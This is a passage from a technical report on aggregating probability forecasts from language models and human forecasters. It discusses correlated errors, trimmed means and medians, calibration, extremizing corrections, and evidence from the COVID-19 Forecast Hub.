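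Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. The value 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit as the number of such models grows indefinitely.

The questions had closed before the models answered them, so the models may have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were both extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not explain the result.

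An effective number of 1.18 makes averaging sound nearly useless, but Spiro's other figures imply a worthwhile gain. The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, an average of 0.175. Subtracting the square of each model's average error leaves an average error variance of V = 0.1625, and the correlations then imply an average covariance of C = 0.125. The models' probabilities were on average b = 0.11 too high. The plain mean of the three estimates would therefore have had a Brier score of

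(V + 2C)/3 + b² = 0.138 + 0.012 = 0.150

That beats the best of the three models. With more and more similar models, the score would approach C + b² = 0.137, so three models already give about two thirds of the possible gain.

The correlation does not capture the shared error term b², because computing a correlation first subtracts each model's average error. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by an average of 0.07 to 0.14. No combination rule considered here removes this bias, although a correction learned from past questions can reduce it.

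### The outcome's own randomness

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the models make the same mistakes. If q is the true chance of an event and y the outcome, a model's error is

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

The difference between a model's forecast and the outcome combines the model's mistake with the randomness of the outcome, which is the same for every model. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) distinguish between treating a forecast as an estimate of a true probability and as an estimate of the outcome. They prefer the second because nobody can observe a true probability, but the distinction matters a great deal for measuring shared mistakes.

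Take events with a true chance of 0.3. The outcome's variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now let two models estimate the chance with completely independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.15, and so a variance of 0.0225. Their errors against the outcome correlate at

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0225) = 0.90

although they have no mistakes in common. Two perfect forecasters would correlate at 1.

The correlation of 0.90 correctly predicts that averaging three such models will lower the total Brier score only slightly, from 0.2325 to 0.2175, or by 6%. But 0.21 of each score is error that no forecaster could have removed. The rest, which comes from the models' mistakes, falls by two thirds, from 0.0225 to 0.0075.

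A rough correction is to subtract the outcome's randomness from both the variance and the covariance. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a combined Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's questions. If their combined forecasts equalled the true chances, the whole 0.084 would be randomness, and the correlation between the models' mistakes would be

(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.1625 − 0.084) = 0.52

Three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

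This correction rests on strong assumptions. The crowd surely makes mistakes too, so 0.084 may overstate the randomness. A value of 0.06 would give a corrected correlation of 0.64. On the other hand, the crowd may have seen more recent news than the models had, which would mean more randomness for the models than for the crowd. A value of 0.10 would give a correlation of 0.40. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes are unrelated to how the random part turned out, which is false wherever a model had learned the outcome in training. Without the flagged questions, the same calculation gives about 0.6.

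The corrected figure is at least consistent with the studies that used fixed answers, where outcomes add no randomness. In those studies, the errors of different models correlated at 0.40 and 0.59. If errors are normal and correlate at 0.5, the median of five estimates has 7% more variance than the mean. This difference is larger than the 2% at a correlation of 0.77, but still small.

Spiro also compares 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters, but these figures probably measure different things. If outcomes contribute 0.084 to every covariance, two forecasters would need error variances of about 0.42 to correlate at only 0.2. That would make them less accurate than someone who always answers 0.5, whose Brier score is 0.25. The comparison therefore doesn't show that language models share three to five times as much of their error as people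 do.

Correlations between forecasts are even harder to interpret than correlations between errors. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven newer models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models' probabilities for a win, a draw or a loss correlated at 0.943. Good forecasters should largely agree, since they all know which team is stronger, and with web search the best model matched the bookmakers' closing odds. The agreement still limited the gain from averaging, which improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047 on a scale from 0 to 2.

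### Reducing the shared error

It is impossible to tell from the estimates alone how much evidence the forecasters share. In an example by Satopää and colleagues, someone picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a flip of the chosen coin come up heads, and both correctly put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The best combined estimate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The mean, the median and the log-odds mean are 2/3 in both cases.

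One way to learn more is to ask each forecaster what the others will say. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) asks every judge for an estimate and for a prediction of the other judges' average. The method then combines the average estimate f and the average prediction g as

3f − 2g = f + 2(f − g)

Judges who have private information expect the others to rely more on what everybody knows, so the average prediction of others' estimates, g, lies closer to the shared information than the average estimate, f. If f is 0.60 and g is 0.55, the method gives 0.70. In the settings the paper considers, the method has a smaller expected squared error than the plain mean. Applied directly to probabilities, it can give values outside the range from 0 to 1, such as 1.15 when f is 0.95 and g is 0.85. It also depends on how well the judges can predict one another's estimates, which an operator would have to test for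 language models.

Past questions can help correct some shared errors but not others. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight-line correction to their models' answers on nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. The correction removed the overall tendency to estimate too high, but left the errors specific to each question almost unchanged. If the models answer 0.6, an aggregator that uses only their answers cannot detect whether they all misjudged that question. Reducing these remaining errors requires a source with different information or a different way of reasoning.

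### When the outlier is the independent model

Such a source will often disagree with the rest of the pool, and trimming removes the estimates that disagree most. A study by Aitchison and colleagues shows how valuable such a source can be. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting. To find the best way to divide five samples per question among the models, they scored the average forecast for each of the 101 possible divisions with at most three samples from any one model.

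The best division used two samples from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Although Grok 4 ranked only third when scored alone, the best division without it scored about 1.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. The best division without the fine-tuned model scored 0.6 points lower. Leaving out just GPT-5 or just Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

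The ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of these gaps. The researchers chose the best division on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they report no confidence intervals. They also tested only averages, so the study doesn't directly show how trimming would have performed.

Suppose five equally accurate models have normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. Four models' errors correlate with one another at 0.8, and the fifth model's errors are independent of theirs.

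| Method | Variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Fifth model alone | 1.00 |
| Mean of the four related models | 0.85 |
| Median of all five | about 0.76 |
| Trimmed mean of all five, one per side | about 0.73 |
| Mean of all five | 0.58 |
| Best weights, 46% on the fifth model | 0.46 |

The fifth model, the only one with independent errors, gives the highest or lowest estimate in about 74% of pools, so the trimmed mean usually drops it. The trimmed mean has 26% more variance than the plain mean, compared with 14% more when all five models have independent errors. The median does even worse. Even the plain mean gives the independent model too little weight, at 20% instead of the optimal 46%.

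The independent model can improve the plain mean even if it is less accurate than the others. If its errors are unbiased and have variance w, the mean of all five models has a variance of (13.6 + w)/25. This is lower than the 0.85 for the mean of the four related models as long as w is below 7.65, so the fifth model helps even if its typical error is up to 2.8 times as large as theirs.

Independent errors help less when models differ greatly in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average accuracy and only −0.10 with how strongly their errors were correlated. The most accurate model had a typical error of 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.9 for the least accurate. In the study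 by Aitchison and colleagues, all five models scored within a few points of one another, so differences between their errors could matter more.

A model's errors can differ from the market's without making the model useful. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared the sizes of ten models' errors with those of market prices on 150 prediction markets. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation with the market, 0.19, but was the second-least accurate model overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had a correlation of 0.21, was the most accurate, and belonged to all the best pairs.

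A model's record on resolved questions can show whether its outlying forecasts add information or are mostly mistakes. Comparing the pool's score with and without the model shows how much it adds, which the model's own score does not. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the weights learned by a trained aggregator likewise followed the independence of the models' errors more closely than their individual accuracy. If the plain mean gets worse whenever a frequently trimmed model is left out, the trimming rule is discarding information. If it gets better, the model's disagreements are mostly mistakes, and removing it from the pool may be simpler than trimming every forecast.

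## How each rule changes calibration

The average of several calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated. If the forecasters rely on different evidence, their mean is too cautious, and dropping the extreme estimates can partly correct this. If they share evidence and are all too confident, dropping estimates does not help and can make calibration worse.

### Why the mean is underconfident

Suppose an event has a base rate of one half, and two forecasters each see one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Given the outcome, the two pieces are independent. Each forecaster says 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated, because 80% of the events that either one rates at 0.8 happen. But when both say 0.8, the probability of the event is

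0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.941

The mean is still 0.8, so it is too low. When the forecasters disagree, the mean is 0.5, which is correct.

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that for quantities such as an inflation rate, a weighted average of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the corresponding result for yes/no events. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, worked out the size of this miscalibration for a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the log score.

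For a yes/no event the calculation is short. A calibrated forecaster who states p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For the mean m of a pool, the same expression is

m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + spread

where the spread is again the variance of the pool around its mean. The mean's probabilities therefore imply a worse score than the members' probabilities do, by the amount of the spread. Its actual score is better than the members' average, also by the amount of the spread. If the members score as well as their own probabilities imply, the mean's score is better than its probabilities imply by twice the spread. In the example the spread is 0.0288 on average. The mean's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.189, and its actual score is 0.131.

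With two forecasters the median has the same fault, since it equals the mean. Adding a third forecaster of the same kind separates them:

| Estimates | How often | True probability | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 26% | 0.985 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The other half of the cases mirror these. The median is right when the forecasters split and too low when they agree, and 90% of the events it rates at 0.8 happen. The mean is too low in both rows. The median is both better calibrated and more accurate here, with a Brier score of 0.102 compared with 0.122 for the mean.

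Noise has a similar effect even when all the forecasters have the same evidence. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random errors tend to push the mean towards 0.5. This is why the mean of a large pool approached 0.046 in the earlier example of noise in log-odds, where the true probability was 0.03. The compression does not push the median towards 0.5.

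### Exterior and interior trimming

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, proposed trimming as a way to adjust a pool's calibration. Their method combines whole distributions, such as economists' forecasts of next year's inflation. The plain pool averages the distributions, and its variance has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

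Exterior trimming drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means. The remaining means are closer together, so the combined distribution is narrower. Interior trimming drops the forecasts with means in the middle, which increases the spread among the remaining means and widens the combined distribution.

Suppose five economists expect inflation of 1.0%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.0%, and each states a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

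| Combination | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each economist alone | 1.00 |
| Mean of all five distributions | 1.19 |
| Exterior trimming, lowest and highest dropped | 1.01 |
| Interior trimming, middle three dropped | 1.41 |

If forecasts made this way have usually missed by about 1 point, the plain pool is too wide and exterior trimming corrects it. If they have usually missed by about 1.4 points, the plain pool is too narrow and interior trimming is the better choice. Using forecasts from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, Jose and colleagues found that trimmed pools can outperform the plain one.

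They recommend interior trimming for forecasters who are overconfident and not very diverse. But its effect is limited when forecasters are not very diverse, because it can only magnify existing disagreement. Suppose the five economists forecast 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%, and each states a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The plain pool has a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and dropping the middle three forecasts raises it only to 0.54. If the actual errors are around 1 point, the pool is still about half as wide as it should be.

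Plain averaging tends to widen the combined forecast, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, think this helps explain why simple averaging has worked so well, since distributions in practice are often too narrow. Averaging cannot correct forecasts that are already too wide, because the combined forecast is always at least as dispersed as the least dispersed individual forecast.

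### Overfit and overconfident forecasts

Individual forecasts can have two faults that push the pool's calibration in opposite directions. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* (2017) models forecasters who overfit, mistaking chance patterns in their data for real ones, and who also state ranges that are too narrow. It finds that the mean's prediction intervals contain the outcome too often and the median's not often enough, and it recommends a trimmed mean instead.

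In a simple model, outcomes vary around a true centre with a variance of 1. Each forecaster misses that centre by an independent error, also with a variance of 1, and states a variance of 0.5. With many forecasters, the mean of their distributions has a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so its 90% intervals contain 96% of outcomes. The median distribution has a variance of 0.5, so its 90% intervals contain only 76%. Dropping the 8% of forecasters with the lowest centres and the 8% with the highest, then averaging the remaining distributions, gives a variance of 1, which matches the outcomes.

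The researchers tested the idea on random forests, a machine-learning method that trains hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the same data and averages their predictions. Each tree is overfit and overconfident. On several well-known data sets, trimming significantly improved the forest's accuracy. Their software, *trimTrees*, grows 500 trees by default and reports the scores of the trimmed and untrimmed forests so users can tune the amount of trimming.

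Random forests suit trimming unusually well because random sampling makes the trees differ, there are hundreds of them, and the data provide many known outcomes for choosing the trim. A pool of five AI models has none of these advantages. The right trim also depends on the balance between the two faults. In the simple model, if each forecaster honestly stated a variance of 1, the median would be calibrated and any lighter trim would leave the pool too wide.

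### Whole distributions and yes/no events

The mean is underconfident for both kinds of forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan proved both cases at once with a calibration check that records how much probability each forecast put at or below the value that occurred. For calibrated forecasts, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Averaging calibrated forecasts that differ always gives a smaller variance, which indicates that the averaged forecast is too wide. For yes/no events, passing this check, with some randomization to handle the jump between no and yes, is equivalent to being calibrated in the ordinary sense. This is no longer true once there are three possible outcomes, and the paper includes an example of a forecast that passes the check although its stated probabilities are wrong.

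The results on trimming apply less directly to yes/no forecasts. Trimming can change the width of a distribution for inflation without moving its centre. A yes/no forecast is a single probability p with variance p(1 − p), so it can become more confident only if p moves towards 0 or 1.

One version of exterior trimming does apply directly. It trims the forecasters' probabilities at each value of the quantity, for example their probabilities that inflation will be 3% or less. At any one value, this is just the trimmed mean of probabilities for a yes/no event. Whether it makes the forecast more confident depends on the shape of the pool:

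| Pool | Mean | Exterior trimming, one per side | Interior trimming, middle three dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.60 | 0.144 | 0.033 | 0.310 |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Trimming doesn't change the forecast in the symmetric pool, so if 0.20 is underconfident, it stays underconfident. Exterior trimming moves the forecast away from 0.5 in the second pool and toward 0.5 in the third. Trimming makes a yes/no forecast more extreme when the outlying estimates are on the 0.5 side of the others. This is common for forecasts near 0 or 1, because estimates have more room to spread in that direction.

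*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each value instead of trimming them. For the five economists, this gives the middle economist's distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.00. For a single yes/no event, the method takes the median of the probabilities. In *From the Editor* (2013), the introduction to the journal issue, Sarin summarizes the paper as arguing that the median works better than the mean.

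Averaging the forecasters' quantiles, such as their 10th and 90th percentiles, also avoids the extra width of the plain average. Krüger shows that under certain conditions the result is more confident than the plain average without being overconfident, although it still isn't fully calibrated. This method isn't useful for yes/no events, because every quantile is either 0 or 1.

### When the models largely agree

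The mean's underconfidence is twice the spread, so it is small when the models hardly disagree. The *AIA Forecaster* report includes scores that we can use to estimate the spread for ten runs of one system. A single run, chosen at random for each question, had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of the ten runs scored 0.1140. The difference, 0.0042, is the average spread. If each run had been calibrated, the mean would have scored only 0.0084 better than its own probabilities implied. For a forecast of 0.80, a gap of that size means that the event happens 81.4% of the time. This leaves very little underconfidence of this kind for trimming to correct.

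None of these rules corrects overconfidence that all the models share, or any other shared error. If five models give probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96 for events that happen only 80% of the time, the mean, the median and both kinds of trimmed mean are all 0.95.

When models usually agree, the useful information may lie in their rare disagreements. Suppose four models give 0.95, one gives 0.60, and the true probability is 0.80, so that 80 of every 100 events with estimates like these happen.

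| Rule | Result | Added to the expected Brier score, true probability 0.80 | Added to the expected Brier score, true probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.880 | 0.0064 | 0.0049 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.920 | 0.0143 | 0.0009 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.950 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Median | 0.950 | 0.0225 | 0 |

The mean is overconfident by 8 percentage points and the median by 15. The four models that agree may all have missed something that only the fifth estimate reflects, such as a legal challenge that could delay the event. Trimming removes that estimate, which worsens calibration. The mean also has the better expected log score, at 0.526 compared with 0.640 for the median (lower is better).

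If the lone estimate is noise, perhaps because the fifth model used an outdated article or one of its runs ended early, the true probability is 0.95. The median is then exactly right and the mean is underconfident by 7 points, so the ranking is reversed. The two rules do equally well when the true probability is 0.915, halfway between their forecasts.

Nobody can tell from one event which case applies, but a record of past pools can help. An aggregator could collect resolved questions on which one model disagreed in this way with four confident ones, and use the median only if more than 91.5% of the events happened. With 40 such questions and independent outcomes, the aggregator would choose the wrong rule about 3% of the time if the true probability is 0.80, and about 14% of the time if it is 0.95. If models rarely disagree like this, it may take thousands of questions to find 40.

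### Recalibrating the combined forecast

Instead of choosing a combination rule for its calibration, an aggregator can combine the estimates first and correct the result afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks the forecast on the log-odds scale:

1. Combine the pool into one probability p.
2. Convert it to log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Multiply L by a factor a, and add a constant c if the forecasts are generally too high or too low.
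4. Convert the result back to a probability.

When c is 0, the four steps reduce to

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

A factor above 1 extremizes the forecast, moving it away from 0.50, and a factor below 1 moves it toward 0.50. With a = √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.67, 0.70 becomes 0.81, 0.80 becomes 0.92 and 0.95 becomes 0.994. A forecast of 0.50 does not change. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 also stay the same because their log-odds are infinite, so they need to be clipped first.

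Whether a combined forecast should move away from 0.5 or toward it depends on why it is miscalibrated. In the example with two forecasters, a mean of 0.80 should be 0.941, which requires multiplying its log-odds by exactly 2. In the pool with four estimates of 0.95 and one of 0.60, the mean of 0.88 should be 0.80, which requires a factor of 0.70. The median of 0.95 requires a factor of 0.47 to reach the same value. Multiplying the log-odds of that pool's mean by √3 would raise the mean to 0.97 and more than quadruple the expected loss from miscalibration.

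Satopää and colleagues worked out how the factor depends on the overlap in the forecasters' information. They assume that each forecaster is calibrated and use a scale based on the normal curve, which behaves much like log-odds. If N forecasters each have a share δ of all the relevant information, any two have a fraction λ of their information in common, and together they have a share δ′, the typical factor is

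N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

The first part has the same form as the effective number of models. For two forecasters who each have 40% of the information, the typical factor is 3.5 if none of their information overlaps, 1.6 if half of it does and 1.1 if 90% does. Models that read the same news articles should therefore need very little extremizing if each is calibrated. The formula gives only the centre of a wide distribution, and the ideal factor for a particular question can be much larger or smaller, or even negative.

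One half is often the wrong point to push away from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that extremizing should mean moving the forecast away from the base rate, and they call the opposite correction antiextremizing. If b is the log-odds of the base rate, the corrected log-odds are

b + a(L − b)

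Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.10 and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 0.30. Each has found reasons to go above the base rate, so the correct combined probability is higher than either forecast. It is 0.62, which the formula gives with a = 2. Pushing the forecast away from one half by the same factor would lower it to 0.155, which is the wrong direction. The formula is equivalent to Platt scaling with the constant c set to (1 − a)b, so Platt scaling can also correct for the base rate.

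Estimating a and c requires resolved questions and the forecasts that the same combination rule gave for them before the outcomes were known. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, then finds the values that would have given the best log score. A few dozen questions are not enough. If the log-odds of the combined forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the right factor is close to 1, the standard error of the estimated factor is about 0.22 with 100 independent questions and about 0.10 with 500. With 100 questions, a factor of 1 can be distinguished from 1.73, but not reliably from 1.3.

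An aggregator without such data can use a fixed factor from theory. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested a factor proposed by the computer scientist Eric Neyman on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Neyman's factor did better than most of the other methods tested and about as well as a constant factor optimized on the data. Those were human forecasts, and combined forecasts from people who find their own information may need more extremizing than those from models that share their sources.

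### How much recalibration gains

The *AIA Forecaster* report, published in November 2025, measured the effect on questions from ForecastBench. The system used OpenAI's o3, a model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers applied several corrections to its forecasts:

| Correction | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None, mean of ten runs | 0.1140 | – |
| Platt scaling, fixed factor √3 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |
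| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 | 0.0069 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on an older question set | 0.1104 | 0.0036 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 | 0.0043 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on an older question set | 0.1134 | 0.0006 |

Correcting the combined forecast with a fixed factor improved this system's score by 0.0064, or 5.6%. The choice of combination rule mattered far less. Scores for the mean, median and trimmed mean differed by at most 0.0004 on the same questions, one-sixteenth of the gain from the correction.

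Fitting the factor on the same benchmark, leaving out the scored question each time, was only slightly better than using √3. Fitting it on the older question set lost almost half of the gain. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as the forecast rises, lost nearly all of its gain in the same test. A more flexible correction fits more of the peculiarities of its original questions, so it loses more of its gain when the new questions are different.

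The disagreement between runs can't explain such a large improvement. A recalibration that lowers the Brier score by 0.0064 implies a typical gap of at least 0.08 between the forecasts and the actual frequencies. If each run had been calibrated, the disagreement would have produced a gap of only about 0.01. Most of the underconfidence must therefore have been in the individual runs, so trimming could not have removed it.

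The researchers attribute it to hedging, which they think probably comes from training with human feedback. In one of their examples, the model estimated the chance that César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would survive the next month. Its response cited the record's 14-year history, which implied a chance of more than 99% for a random week, and then lowered the estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. This is weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because the month included the Olympic final, where a new record was more likely than usual. The improvement in the scores is better evidence than any single answer.

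The largest gains came from forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. This matches the formula. If √3 is the right factor, correcting 0.70 to 0.81 improves the expected Brier score by 0.013, while correcting 0.55 to 0.59 improves it by 0.001 and correcting 0.95 to 0.994 improves it by 0.002. Mistakes near 0 or 1 matter more under the log score. If 0.95 was already right, extremizing it to 0.994 worsens the expected log score from 0.199 to 0.261.

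The right factor differs between forecasters. On these questions it was 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A newer model that hedges less would need a smaller factor, and one that often answers 0 or 100 might need a factor below 1. The right factor also depends on the combination rule. In the example with three forecasters, the mean needs a factor of about 3 and the median about 1.6.

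Recalibration can reverse the ranking of the rules. In that example, the median's Brier score of 0.102 beat the mean's 0.122 before any correction. With the best possible correction for each, the mean scores 0.085 and the median 0.093. The mean is 0.80 when all three forecasters agree and 0.60 when they split, so a correction can treat the two cases differently. The median is 0.80 in both cases, so any correction must treat them the same way. An aggregator with enough resolved questions should therefore recalibrate each rule before comparing them.

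## Comparisons on human, economic and epidemic forecasts

The median's advantage over the mean depends heavily on what people are forecasting. One long comparison found the median 43% more accurate for total COVID-19 deaths in US states. For yes/no questions on Metaculus, the difference was less than 1%. Most published comparisons are about quantities, such as deaths or economic figures, so their results apply only partly to probabilities.

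### Economic and business forecasts

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, compared trimmed and Winsorized means with the plain mean. Both were slightly more accurate than the plain mean and made large errors less likely, and they differed little from each other. Jose and Winkler suggest trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or Winsorizing 15–45%, and going further when the forecasts vary more. If these percentages are shares of the whole pool, trimming twenty forecasts means dropping one to three from each end. With five forecasts, dropping just one from each end would remove 40% of the pool, which is above the suggested range.

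The advice to trim more when forecasts vary more makes sense if they vary mainly because of errors. If they vary because some forecasters know more than others, heavier trimming discards more information.

Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, used data from the M4 competition, a contest to forecast 100,000 time series. They started with the nine methods behind the contest's best combination, removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, and took a trimmed mean of the rest. This trimmed mean was almost as accurate as the best combination, and it was easier to produce and had a lower risk of a bad forecast. Even without the screening, a trimmed mean of all nine methods had a lower risk than their plain mean.

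Studies have reached different conclusions about the best rule for combining interval forecasts, which give a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, summarize three. Park and Budescu asked volunteers for ranges on general knowledge and financial questions, and found that trimming beat the mean and the median. Gaba and colleagues studied staff at a brokerage firm and professional economic forecasters, and found that the best rule depended on whether the forecasters were overconfident or underconfident. Grushka-Cockayne and Jose used intervals from statistical methods on the M4 series, and found that the median did well, as did interior trimming, which widens the combined interval.

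### Why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub dropped the mean

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts from research teams in April 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the combined forecasts. Each week, the teams predicted deaths in every state for the next one to four weeks. They gave 23 quantiles, from the 1% quantile, which deaths had a 1% chance of staying below, to the 99% quantile. At each quantile, the Hub first used the mean of the teams' numbers, then switched to the median in the week ending 25 July 2020, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

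The organisers switched to the median because teams occasionally submitted forecasts that were far off. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) attribute these forecasts to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that could not handle faulty data. In the early months the organisers removed such forecasts by hand. In *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2021) explain that the median allowed the organisers to include every forecast that passed a basic format check.

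On 13 June 2020, some teams' forecasts for California had extremely high upper quantiles, which pulled up the mean much more than the median. *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (Brooks, Ray and colleagues, 2020) includes this example in the Hub's first detailed comparison of the rules. In that comparison, the median beat the mean for most combinations of forecast date and horizon, and its scores varied less from week to week.

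The Hub's researchers compared the rules using the weighted interval score. For a quantile with probability τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the score is

2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at most q, and 2τ(y − q) if y is greater

The total score is the average over all the quantiles, and lower is better. For the middle quantile, where τ is 0.5, the score is the absolute error. A 97.5% quantile that is 1,000 deaths too high scores 50 points, and one that is 1,000 too low scores 1,950. Unlike the Brier score, this score has no maximum.

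Ray and colleagues' 2022 study covers a development period from July 2020 to April 2021 and a test period from May 2021 to March 2022, for which they fixed the methods in advance. The median usually scored better than the mean, both on average and at its worst, often by a large margin. The two rules scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean had a worse average because it occasionally failed badly.

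The median tended to give lower forecasts than the mean, which worsened calibration for cases, where the combined forecasts were already too low. For deaths, neither the median nor the mean was consistently better calibrated.

### When a third of the forecasts are wrong

The clearest failure of averaging came after the Hub had switched to the median. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of earlier deaths. About a third of the forecasts submitted that week treated the jump as real and predicted far more deaths than Ohio had ever reported. The median stayed reasonable, but an experimental weighted mean did not, even though it gave the faulty forecasts little weight. For example, a weight of 1% on a forecast of 100,000 deaths adds 1,000 deaths to the result.

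A trimmed mean would also have needed a heavy trim, because the faulty forecasts were all too high and dropping 10% or 20% from each end would have left some of them in the average. The median still works when a third of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, but it would have failed if the batch of old deaths had misled more than half of the teams.

An extreme forecast could also be right. At the start of new waves, only one or two models correctly predicted the rapid growth in cases. In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one in the Hub to predict the rapid rise of the Delta wave. The median gave that forecast no more influence than any other high forecast. It would also have been hard to pick out the correct forecasts by automatic screening, because the few successful forecasts of exponential growth looked very much like earlier ones that had been badly wrong.

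### Weights based on past accuracy

Instead of treating all the teams equally, a combined forecast can give more weight to the more accurate ones. Ray and colleagues tested a version that selected the ten best models of the previous twelve weeks and weighted them by their scores in that period. It could combine them with either a weighted mean or a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on each side.

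For US deaths, the weighted median beat the plain median nearly every week, and in November 2021 the Hub adopted it for death forecasts. A few models had been consistently good at forecasting deaths, partly because earlier case numbers help predict them.

In the 2021–22 test, weighting models by their recent success gave worse case forecasts than treating them equally. The weighted mean and weighted median both had average scores more than 2,000 points worse than the plain median's. Weighting did worse because recent success did not always last. The Karlen-pypm model gained weight after predicting the rise of the Delta wave, but it kept predicting growth as the wave faded and became the worst model within weeks. Another model did much the same in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

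In a later analysis, limiting any one model's weight to 20–30% greatly improved the weighted case forecasts, and the Hub adopted a limit of 30%. This result is less certain than the main test because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the outcomes. A weighted median limits the effect of an extreme forecast from a model with little weight, but not from a model whose good record has given it a dominant weight.

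### Deaths in small and large states

Taylor and Taylor's 2020 study shows that the best rule can depend on the size of the numbers. They combined forecasts, made between April and August 2020, of total deaths since the pandemic began. The table gives the average score for 95% intervals, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the number of deaths by which the outcome falls outside it.

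| Rule | 22 states with under 1,000 deaths | 25 states with 1,000 to 10,000 | Four worst-hit states and US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% per end | 157 | 792 | 12,846 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% per end | 95 | 563 | 12,833 |
| Trimmed mean, 30% per end | 88 | 554 | 13,255 |
| Trimmed mean, 40% per end | 86 | 559 | 13,486 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |

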